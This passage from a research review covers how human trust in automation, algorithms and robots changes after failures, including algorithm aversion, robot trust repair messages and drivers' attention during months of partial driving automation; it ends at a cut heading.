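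This supports the idea that experience reduces the effect of failures on trust, at least over 100 trials. But the comparison was somewhat uneven, because Guo and Yang had modified both rival models to use only the record of successes and failures. This removed the measure of plant output that Lee and Moray's equation was built around. Regular ratings also helped keep the model's predictions accurate. When it received a rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085.

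A model can fit well on average and still describe some people badly. Guo and Yang sorted their participants by prediction error and average trust, and found three types. *Bayesian decision makers*, the largest group, changed their trust roughly as the model predicted. *Oscillators* had wide swings in trust, and *disbelievers* reported very low trust almost throughout. Participants were classed as Bayesian largely because this model could predict their ratings, so the name isn't evidence of careful reasoning.

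### Differences between people

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, found the same types among 45 people searching 100 simulated houses. A drone advised them whether to send in an armoured robot first, which was safer but slower. Disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than the other two types and were less extroverted than oscillators. Oscillators were more frustrated by the task than Bayesian decision makers. The model's average error was 0.127, higher than in the drone-image experiment, perhaps because a trade-off between speed and safety makes it harder to say whether advice was good.

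Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, studied a larger group with a poorer system. Their 130 participants had to keep a drifting circle on target while a detector that was 62% to 70% reliable indicated whether a set of four photos contained a threat. Participants could accept the detector's result or leave the steering display to look at the photos. The researchers classed 91 people as Bayesian, 25 as disbelievers and 14 as oscillators. These proportions did not differ significantly with the detector's reliability.

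Disbelievers checked the photos in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the Bayesian group. They scored no better at finding threats, partly because the scoring rewarded speed, and they steered worse. They were also more neurotic on average and again expected less of automation. Oscillators scored higher on extraversion and positive mood, but there were only 14 of them, so this description is tentative.

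Chung and Yang built a decision tree that predicted a person's type from seven traits with 70% accuracy. Always guessing "Bayesian decision maker" would be just as accurate, because 70% of the participants were that type. Unlike constant guessing, the tree identified most of the disbelievers and oscillators, but it must have mislabelled many Bayesian decision makers.

In the Bayesian group, the fitted weights averaged 2.21 for a success and 1.88 for a failure, so there was no negativity bias. Among disbelievers, they averaged 0.43 for a success and 6.48 for a failure. Failures also outweighed successes across all participants, at 2.57 to 1.64, but only because of the disbelievers, so an average over everyone can show a bias that most people do not have.

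Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Their 51 participants supervised simulated robots searching for survivors and reported each rise or fall in their trust. About 33% lost trust quickly and gained it slowly, 8% showed the opposite pattern, and 59% seemed to respond roughly symmetrically, although in the model for this largest group, trust still responded about 2.7 times as strongly to worse-than-expected performance as to better. People's responses also changed between their first and second sessions, so a person may not always stay the same type.

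Chung and Yang's weights come from a detector that was wrong about a third of the time, so they are probably a poor guide to how quickly people would come to trust an excellent one. Their averages imply that, with a system that never failed, the average disbeliever would need about 610 successes in a row to reach trust of 0.5, and the average Bayesian decision maker about 420 to reach 0.9. But the glass inspectors in the study by Yu and colleagues gave a perfect monitor their highest ratings after only 13. Averages of fitted values can also be misleading if a few people's trust barely moved.

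## When one visible error makes people abandon a better forecaster

Trust that falls after a failure can recover over the next dozen trials if the person keeps using the system. Someone who can give the task to another forecaster may do so before then. Psychologists who study forecasting have therefore looked at what people choose after seeing an algorithm make mistakes. *Algorithm aversion* is their term for choosing a human over an algorithm that forecasts better. *Algorithm appreciation* is the opposite tendency, to give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than from a person.

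### Betting on a model or on oneself

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies that provide the best-known evidence. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school. They read the applications of real past students and predicted how well each had done, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

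One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Another group made 15 forecasts of their own with the same feedback, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for all of the next ten students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1. In *An example data analysis*, Collins recomputed the results from the original data.

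| What participants had seen | Number who chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 59 of 91 | 65% |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 | 63% |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 | 26% |
| Both | 21 of 90 | 23% |

Seeing the model's errors cut the share of people who chose it from 64% to 24%, while seeing their own errors hardly changed people's choices. Yet the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Most people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, but even these people chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform.

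In another of the studies, participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part earlier. Seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it, so pride in one's own judgement does not fully explain the effect.

These people saw 15 forecasts that missed by about 23 percentiles on average, so it would be an exaggeration to say that a single error drove them away. Guessing the 50th percentile for every student would miss by about 25 if the students were spread evenly, so the model did not look impressive. People who had not seen it perform greatly overestimated its accuracy. They expected 47% of its forecasts to fall within five percentiles of the truth, but the average bonus implies that only about 18% did. Those who had watched only the model estimated 28%, which was still too high but much closer.

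People therefore had reason to lose some trust in the model, but they were mistaken to bet on their own forecasts, only about 14% of which came that close.

In two online studies, people predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. The model had a larger advantage than in the first study, with errors about half the size of the participants' errors. Seeing both sets of forecasts still made people less likely to choose the model, but the paper's test statistics imply a drop of only about 15 percentage points, compared with 41 in the first study. A bigger advantage may make people less likely to abandon an algorithm, but these studies also used different participants and a different task, and the bet covered only one forecast.

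### Why the choice moved more than the ratings

Choosing a forecaster is a measure of reliance. Unlike rating the model too low, betting on the worse forecaster reduces a participant's expected earnings. But the expected loss in the first study was only 40 cents, so people could act on a mild dislike of the model at little cost.

Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. Confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 among those who had not seen it perform and 2.6 among those who had. Confidence in their own forecasts was about 2.6 in both groups. Participants who had seen the model perform were thus about equally confident in the model and themselves, and most of them chose their own forecasts.

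This differs from Patton and Wickens's finding that reliability changes trust ratings more than it changes use. A small change in confidence can reverse an all-or-nothing choice if the two options are close. An operator who can keep the automation on and check it more often does not face such a choice.

Confidence does not fully explain these choices, because most people who were equally confident in both forecasters bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. People who had seen both forecasters perform later estimated that the model came within five percentiles of the true value 37% of the time and that they did so 32% of the time, but 77% of them had bet on themselves. People may want a clearer reason to give up control than a slight advantage in accuracy.

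Self-confidence also affected people's choices. In a study where everyone saw both sets of forecasts, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth. This easier target made them more confident in their own forecasts but not in the model's, and they chose the model less often.

### The expectation of perfection

Human-factors researchers had described a similar reaction more than ten years earlier. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students look for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain with the help of an automated aid. At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err.

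Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so they notice and remember its errors. Explaining why an automated aid errs could help people see an error as a known limitation. But in these studies, explanations increased trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve them.

Dietvorst and colleagues found very high expectations too. In the larger airline study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. They were also too optimistic about themselves, expecting 17 exact answers and getting about two.

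Disappointment that the model is imperfect does not fully explain why people abandon it. People in every group thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Even among individuals who believed this, 55% of those who had seen the model perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

The kind of error also matters. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people search for targets with an aid that failed either only on hard trials or also on trials that people found easy. Those who saw it fail on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more on the hard trials, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall.

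People may reasonably doubt an adviser who makes a mistake they would never make, because a person who fails at an easy task will usually fail at a hard one. But the tasks that are difficult for a machine may not be the ones that are difficult for a person, so the same inference can lead people to reject good advice. People are also most likely to notice errors on tasks they find easy, so an aid's reputation may depend too much on those errors.

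People may also judge an error by whether they expect the forecaster to learn from it. Participants in the 2015 studies thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. *Preventing algorithm aversion* reports five studies with 1,167 people in which labelling an algorithm as "learning" increased its use. *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 905 people in which the preference for humans over AI shrank when both improved over time. One task was judging tattoo designs, so the effect is not confined to numerical forecasts.

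### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) challenged the idea that people generally distrust algorithms. In its experiments, people made a numerical estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. They moved further towards the advice if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference was weaker among experts and when the alternative to the algorithm was people's own judgement.

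Logg and colleagues' finding of "algorithm appreciation" conflicts less with the 2015 finding of "algorithm aversion" than the names suggest. Their participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, and about two-thirds of Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model's errors also chose it. Both sets of results are consistent with people starting out willing to use an algorithm and becoming less willing once they see how often it is wrong.

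Other experiments show that experience can have the opposite effect. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) asked 143 students to predict whether a share price would rise or fall. In each of 40 rounds, the students chose between making their own forecast and using an algorithm that they knew was right 70% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. They earned 50 cents for each correct forecast, and after every round they saw how much they would have earned by always using the algorithm.

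The students chose the algorithm only 25% of the time in the first five rounds but 51% of the time in the last five, even though they kept seeing it make errors. Nearly all of the increase came in the first half of the experiment. In the last five rounds, they still gave up money by not choosing the algorithm about half the time.

Experience may have changed different beliefs in the two experiments. Dietvorst's participants greatly overestimated the model at first, so watching it lowered their opinion of it. The students already knew the algorithm's accuracy and mainly had to learn that their own hunches were no better than chance.

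*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) comes closer to testing the effect of a single error. Its 87 participants forecast river levels to decide how high to stack sandbags against a flood. Half received advice from an algorithm, and half received the same advice, supposedly from a human expert. The advice was badly wrong in the first of ten rounds and good in the other nine. Participants who followed it in the first round lost 30% of their starting money.

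After the error, participants did not turn away from the algorithm more than from the expert, and those advised by the algorithm then increased their use of advice more. Because everyone saw the error, the experiment cannot show how much the error reduced the use of advice in either group. With 87 people, it could also have missed a modest difference between the two advisers.

A good decision can have a bad outcome, and people sometimes recognize this. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes an experiment in which people could let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. Most stuck with their initial choice of whether to delegate. A payoff of zero made participants more likely to leave an algorithm that tried to imitate their own preferences, but not one that maximized expected winnings.

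### What a little control changes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later tested a way to keep people from rejecting a better forecaster. In the first study of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), people predicted high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. They knew the model's forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% if they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

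The amount of control hardly mattered. In another study, 71% of people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles and 68% when they could adjust them by up to two, compared with 47% when they could not adjust them at all. People who could adjust the forecasts also changed them by less than they were allowed to.

These people chose before seeing the model's individual errors. A further study with 818 people tested whether control still helped after they had seen them. Participants first made ten forecasts with the model, whose numbers some could adjust and others had to accept, and then learned how large the errors had been. Only those who had been unable to make changes became less satisfied and less confident. When everyone chose a method for ten more forecasts, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model were willing to use it unchanged, compared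 with 12% of the others.

Adjusting the forecasts may make people feel partly responsible for the errors, or show them how hard the task is. Either way, the all-or-nothing choice in the 2015 studies probably exaggerated how much people would reject a model they could occasionally overrule.

Kilburn and Jackson (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, found that experience with a decision aid lowered trust in it, and that being able to customize the aid made no significant difference to trust. Their conference abstract gives little detail, and customizing an aid may not be the same as correcting its answers. People may also agree to use an adjustable aid without trusting it more.

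### When an AI corrects a human expert

People increasingly get advice from professionals who use AI, so they may see the AI catch a professional's mistake. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied this with 157 people who planned a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. In some versions, the adviser missed that a course was invalid, and an AI assistant caught the problem, either automatically or when the adviser asked it to check. In versions without AI, the adviser found the mistake in a rule book. Every participant ended up with a correct schedule.

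The adviser's mistake lowered trust in the adviser and made participants less willing to use the same adviser again. Trust in the AI did not change significantly, even though it had caught the mistake. Whether the AI checked automatically or on request made no significant difference either.

A medical follow-up by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) gave similar results. 166 people imagined being the patient as they watched a technician perform an ultrasound scan for blood clots. Across the two studies, errors worsened all eight measures of how people judged the human expert but had comparatively little effect on trust in the AI. Participants in the medical study also thought the technician was more expert when the AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician worked alone or asked for the AI's help.

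These results complicate the idea that people readily forgive human mistakes. Participants in the 2015 studies kept betting on humans whose errors they had seen, but they were betting on themselves or another amateur. People may expect more of a professional. The adviser and the technician also provided the service themselves, while the AI worked in the background.

The AI was always right in these two studies, so they do not show whether people would abandon an AI after seeing it make a mistake. They suggest that an AI gains little trust by correcting someone else, at least in a single encounter.

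### What makes people leave

People are more likely to abandon a system if they have an alternative that seems about as good. The life-support students had to keep using their diagnostic aid after an early error, so they saw its later successes. Dietvorst's participants could choose their own forecasts instead, and after seeing the model's errors, they were about as confident in their own forecasts as in the model's.

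People must also recognize that the system was wrong before an error can make them abandon it. The forecasters learned the right answer after every prediction, so they could see even small errors. People who use an aid without such feedback may overlook its subtle errors and react mainly to those they would never have made themselves.

Abandoning a better forecaster does more harm when people choose only once, because they cannot correct the mistake. The students predicting share prices could return to the algorithm in any round, and many did. They also saw how it would have performed in the rounds when they had not used it. Outside the laboratory, people who stop using a system rarely get that information, so they may never return to it even though they could.

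## How trust recovers when robots fail and apologise

After a robot makes an error, people may stop using it for good, so designers have looked for ways to regain their trust with words. *Trust repair* means any attempt to restore trust after a failure, either through renewed good performance or through a message.

*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes four common messages. An apology expresses regret, an explanation gives the reason for the failure, a promise commits the robot to doing better, and a denial rejects the blame or shifts it elsewhere.

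Suppose a robot brings a builder the wrong brick. If the robot brings the right one next time, the builder has new evidence that it can do the job. An explanation helps the builder judge the robot only if the explanation is true. An apology is hardly evidence of ability, although it may change how the builder feels about the robot.

### An apology from a construction robot

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) tracked the trust of 30 students who worked with a four-legged robot in a laboratory. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in storage in the other. In each task, it first succeeded and displayed a happy face. It then failed, displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

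| Moment | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Before working with the robot | 65.3 | – |
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a short pause | 65.2 | 61.0 |

The failed delivery lowered trust by 19.5 points, and trust rose by 8.6 points after the apology, or 44% of the loss. In the counting task, trust rose by 38% of the loss.

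These percentages may overstate the apology's effect. Every student received an apology, so there was no group that waited in silence to show how much trust would have returned as the annoyance faded. Students may also have guessed that the experimenters expected a higher rating after an apology. Trust did not rise during the pause that followed, which is some evidence against an effect of time alone, but trust may still recover on its own in the first moments after a failure.

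After the failed delivery, the robot's apology brought ratings of its friendliness and communication back to the high 70s, but raised ratings of its reliability and consistency only from the low 50s to the low 60s. That seems reasonable, since the students had seen no new evidence that the robot could deliver a brick. Among the five students with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell after the apology. Several of the sceptics said that on a noisy building site, immediate action would be worth more than an apology.

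Trust rose from 65.2 at the end of the delivery task to 74.2 after the success in the counting task. That one success, accompanied by a happy face, raised trust about as much as an apology had and brought it within 2.3 points of its earlier peak. The comparison is rough because some students may have done the counting task first; Naderi and colleagues report that they randomized the task order.

### Explanations and denials from a delivery robot

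*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) compared messages shown after a robot failed, using data from 16 people who played hospital workers online. In each of 60 trials, participants chose whether to let the robot deliver medicine by itself or to steer it by hand, and then did a counting task. The robot succeeded in 75% of the deliveries it made by itself. After each failure, participants saw a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial that blamed something else, such as an absent recipient.

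The researchers assumed that a person's trust is always either high or low. They could not observe trust directly, so they inferred it from behaviour using a hidden Markov model. With this model, they found the two states that best explained when people sent the robot, and estimated how often each kind of event moved people from one state to the other. In the high-trust state, people sent the robot on all the simple deliveries and 91% of the complex ones. In the low-trust state, they sent it about half the time.

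| What happened in the trial | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded | 100% | 21% |
| Robot failed, denial | 88% | 0% |
| Robot failed, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Robot failed, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Robot failed, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Person steered by hand | 14% | 0% |

Of the four messages, the long explanation was the most likely to restore low trust, but an ordinary success was twice as likely to do so. The long explanations also described a remedy, such as cleaning a smudged camera, and people may have responded more to the remedy than to the detail.

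The estimates are rough because participants would have seen only about 240 failures, or 60 for each message, even if they had always sent the robot. Every failure came with a message, so the denial may have been no better than silence. Each trial also introduced a robot with a new name, so the model describes trust in a fleet of robots more than trust in the one that had failed.

In the model, if a person with low trust sent the robot every time and it always succeeded, trust would return after about five deliveries on average. But people with low trust steered by hand about half the time, and the robot failed in a quarter of its deliveries, so a success would restore trust in only about one trial in 13. Recovery is slow partly because people who distrust the robot give it fewer chances to succeed.

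### Why the success of denial is a warning

Denial kept trust high without improving the robot's performance. Participants earned 50 points when the robot succeeded, lost 100 when it failed and earned 30 when they steered by hand. With a success rate of 75%, sending the robot earned 12.5 points on average. Steering by hand would have earned more on average unless the robot succeeded in at least 87% of its deliveries. The denials therefore helped preserve trust that was already too high for the task.

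A company that chose its robot's messages solely to protect trust would choose denials, true or not. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against false denials for this reason. This objection does not apply to true denials, because a failure the robot did not cause is weak evidence against the robot.

Other experiments had mixed results for denial. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), denial, a promise and a justification each repaired trust in a robot. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. Esterwood found that denial was consistently the least effective message in a virtual warehouse where a robot picked out boxes.

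One possible reason is that the warehouse participants could see that the robot had chosen the wrong box by comparing the serial number on each box with the number on a display. The hospital workers had no way to find out whether a recipient had really been absent.

### How much a message adds

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert pooled 22 studies with 3,763 participants to compare repair messages with no repair. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that the messages had a statistically significant effect, but that Esterwood considered it too small to matter in practice. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the small overall effect makes it less likely that the apology alone produced the 44% recovery in the construction study.

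Even when trust-repair messages have a small effect on average, some can work well at the right moment. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, tested this with 319 people in a virtual office. A robot led them to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout route. A fire alarm then sounded, and they had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign marked another exit about as far away.

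After the robot had guided them directly, 71% of participants followed it in the emergency, compared with 24% after it had taken a roundabout route. An apology or promise immediately after the detour did not significantly change the share who followed. The same message during the emergency raised the share close to the level for the direct guide. In a direct comparison of early and late messages, however, only the promise worked significantly better when it came late.

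Telling people that the robot's exit was closer also worked, even though this was false. Participants had 30 seconds to escape, so they could hardly check. The experiment excluded the 29% of people who could not identify the robot's message afterwards, so the effect on everyone who saw it would probably be smaller.

### When failures repeat

Apologies may become less effective if the robot keeps failing. *Robot* (2023), a news article from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. After each mistake, the robot offered an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these fully restored people's belief that the robot was trustworthy.

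As Esterwood later noted, the experiment measured trustworthiness only once, at the end, so the messages could have been just as ineffective after the first mistake. The experiment therefore does not show that repair stops working at the third mistake, although Robert compared the result to the saying "three strikes and you're out". In a related study that measured trust after each mistake, repair had a significant effect only after the second mistake.

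It is also unclear that trust should have recovered fully. Each session in Esterwood's warehouse study had ten boxes, and a robot that picks three wrong boxes out of ten is not very reliable. People who believed its third apology as readily as its first would be ignoring its earlier mistakes.

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, cite an experiment in which trust fell further when a robot failed after promising to improve than when it had not responded to its earlier failure. Compensation may be safer than a promise, as it was the most effective response to repeated violations of trust in *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025).

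Tabatabaei and colleagues tested whether people forgive a repeated mistake more easily than a series of different ones. A robot arm and a participant took turns placing pieces in six puzzles. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to grip a piece. Eighteen people saw the same failure three times, and 36 saw each failure once.

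Trust averaged 6.7 out of 7 after the first puzzle, which had no errors, and 5.7 after the first failure. It did not fall significantly further after the second and third failures. The paper's abstract reports smaller losses of trust when the failures were all alike, but the difference was not statistically significant. People rated the robot less intelligent after a second failure of a new kind, but this result was only just significant and had disappeared by the third failure.

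A predictable failure could still be easier to tolerate. If a robot always drops the square piece, its partner can watch for that and trust it with the other pieces. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which people came to trust a robot more over several sessions even though its error rate stayed the same. Their own experiment was too short for people to learn much in this way, and only six people saw each type of repeated failure.

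Acknowledging the failure had a clearer effect. Each participant encountered three robot failures, and the robot ignored one of them. After another, it said vaguely that something might have gone wrong and asked the participant to fix it if necessary. After the remaining one, it named the problem, apologised, and corrected the mistake if there was one. Both kinds of acknowledgement raised trust after a misplaced or dropped piece, and their effects did not differ reliably.

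When the robot froze, acknowledging the error made no reliable difference, perhaps because there was nothing to fix. Some participants had mistaken the freeze for normal processing time. But when the robot ignored a dropped piece, its partner had to work out whether to step in. Acknowledging such an error also shows that the robot can detect it, which is useful evidence about how it will perform next time.

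### People who followed a robot that had just failed

In these experiments, people trusted a robot less after it failed, but *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports a different result from a real building. A robot guided people to a room, and then artificial smoke and a fire alarm simulated an emergency. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot's directions, although it had just guided half of them badly.

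Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that the experiment had 42 volunteers, most of them college students. The robot led some of them into the wrong room and circled twice before taking them to the right one. With others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down. When participants later opened the door to a smoky hallway, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in through.

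Some participants began to question the robot when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The main result rests on 13 people who had seen poor guidance. If 80% of people would follow such a robot, a group of 13 would all follow it about one time in 18. The true share may therefore be well below 100%, but it is very unlikely to be as low as the 24% in the virtual office. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) found in another online experiment that poor guidance through a maze cut self-reported trust by 53%, and that people's trust closely matched their decision to use the robot again.

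The researchers suggest that participants saw the robot as an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. Another possibility is a *demand effect*, in which people do what they think the experimenters want. The participants had come to a university to take part in a study, and the experimenters had already asked them to follow this robot once. Anyone who suspected that the fire was staged would have seen little risk in following the robot again.

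People may also have taken the robot's route because smoke filled the hallway they had come through, which could have made the back exit look safer even without the robot. Comparing the robot with an ordinary sign pointing the same way would help separate trust in the robot from the wish to avoid smoke.

The original paper, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, describes the overtrust as "preliminary evidence" that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or show clearly when they are malfunctioning. Alan Wagner, who co-wrote that paper, later worked with other colleagues on *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), which used a simulated evacuation where a robot and a crowd went different ways. Explanations made people more likely to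 follow the robot. This is consistent with people deferring to robots in emergencies, but the study did not test whether they would do so after the robot had failed.

### How long full recovery takes

Trust can return to its earlier level within minutes. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a 20-minute firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, the robot refused to help for 30 seconds because it was rescuing someone out of sight. Half the players were told only that it was busy, and the rest that it had to help someone leave the building. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10.

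| | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told only that the robot was busy | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Told about the evacuation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Explaining the refusal barely reduced the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely as the robot went back to helping. Without an explanation, about half of the lost trust returned. Players who knew the reason may have treated the refusal as an exception, so the robot's later help did more to restore their trust.

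Trust was easier to recover fully in Webb and colleagues' study because the robot had a good reason to refuse and had not made an error. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), however, explaining an error repaired every aspect of a partner's perceived trustworthiness, while explaining a deliberate choice repaired only perceived ability. Webb and colleagues' players may have been more forgiving because the robot chose to rescue someone.

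The result also depends on how trust is measured. On a longer questionnaire that players completed before and after the game, average trust fell by 5.8 points out of 100 with the explanation and 6.4 without it. The 5.8-point fall was not statistically significant, but the two falls were nearly the same size, so the questionnaire alone gives little reason to think that the explanation helped.

Recovery took about five good trials in the pasteurization equation and about 20 correct diagnoses in the life-support task, so it is hard to give a general figure in minutes or trials. No robot experiment with a reported length lasted more than about two hours, so these experiments cannot show whether restored trust lasts until the next day, or whether a failure a week later would reduce trust more because of the first one.

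Behaviour and trust ratings don't recover in a fixed order. The life-support students kept checking more after much of their trust had returned. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, reported reliance recovered but trust did not. In the construction study, 90% of students would have given the robot another chance after one failure and an apology, though their trust was still well below its peak. After two failures, 63% would have.

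The effort each behaviour takes may explain part of the difference. An extra check takes a few seconds, so a person can keep it up long after a failure. People who stop using a brick-carrying robot have to carry the bricks themselves, which gives them a reason to use it again before they fully trust it.

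## What months of driver assistance do to attention on public roads

Partial driving automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Volvo's Pilot Assist, keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver must still watch the road and take over at once if the system makes a mistake. Adaptive cruise control manages only speed and distance.

Supervising such a car resembles the engine-monitoring task, because the driver mostly watches a system that works. Unlike in that task, drivers use the system on their own journeys for weeks or years, serious failures are rare, and missing one can be fatal. Much of the evidence on how drivers change over time comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They lent people cars with cameras and sensors for about four weeks, so their results cover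 only the first month of use.

### Four weeks in a Volvo

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) followed ten volunteers who drove a Volvo S90. The longer they used Pilot Assist, the more often they handled a phone or took both hands off the wheel. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were no more distracted than when they drove manually.

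Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, reanalysed these drivers along with 19 others from the Boston area. All 29 drove the same two cars, but Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project. An early group of ten drove before either update. A middle group of ten drove after the first update, which kept the automatic steering working on more stretches of road. A late group of nine drove after the second, which made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent.

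The table shows shares of highway driving time in the first two weeks and in the last two. Distraction includes eating, grooming, reaching for things, and using a phone or the car's controls by hand.

| Group | Distracted, driving by hand | Distracted, using Pilot Assist | Both hands off, using Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 12.1% → 16.8% | 5.7% → 18.8% | 0.5% → 6.2% |
| Middle | 12.8% → 9.6% | 7.4% → 24.7% | 0.1% → 0.0% |
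| Late | 15.2% → 18.7% | 31.8% → 33.7% | 1.5% → 2.0% |

The early and middle groups were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand, which suggests that they were monitoring it closely. By the second half of the month, they were more distracted with it than when driving by hand. From the start, drivers in the late group were distracted about a third of the time.

These percentages come from very little driving. The ten people in the early group used Pilot Assist for a combined one hour in the last two weeks of usable highway video, so 6.2% of that time is less than four minutes. The middle group's 24.7% is about nine minutes. The early group's increase in hands-off driving was statistically significant, but its increase in distraction was not. In a larger study, *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, the US road-safety agency NHTSA lent ten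 cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each.

The small amounts of use may also explain why the late group looks different. Its members averaged about two hours of Pilot Assist use in the first two weeks, compared with about 16 to 18 minutes over the whole month in the other groups. If attention drops within the first hour of use, a two-week average would hide the drop. But the late group also did more highway driving, had newer software and received training that emphasized the system's benefits, so the cause is uncertain.

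According to a correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the early drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. In the 2024 analysis, the odds of doing so were about 17 times as high as when driving by hand in the same two weeks, and about ten times as high as in the first two weeks of Pilot Assist.

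### How drivers learned the timing of Autopilot's reminders

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied 14 first-time users of partial automation who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot monitored their attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it displayed a grey icon and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, usually within about 15 seconds, it displayed a red icon and sounded a warning tone. If the driver still did nothing, the car slowed down and Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the trip.

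| Week | First-stage reminders only, per 1,000 miles | Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Drivers triggered more reminders as the month went on but let fewer of them escalate. In both the first week and the last, they took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand on the wheel after a reminder, but in the last week they removed their hands again about a second sooner. They seem to have learned how long they could keep their hands off the wheel and what they had to do to silence the reminder.

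The researchers also coded drivers' behaviour from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it. Around reminders that did not escalate, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and last weeks. Time spent looking away from both the road and the car's screen rose by 9 points, but time spent looking at the screen fell by 8, so the time spent looking at the road hardly changed.

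The researchers did not examine whole trips, so a rise in distraction around reminders may not mean an equal rise overall. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the decline in lockouts mostly reflects how that person adapted.

### Trust at ten intersections

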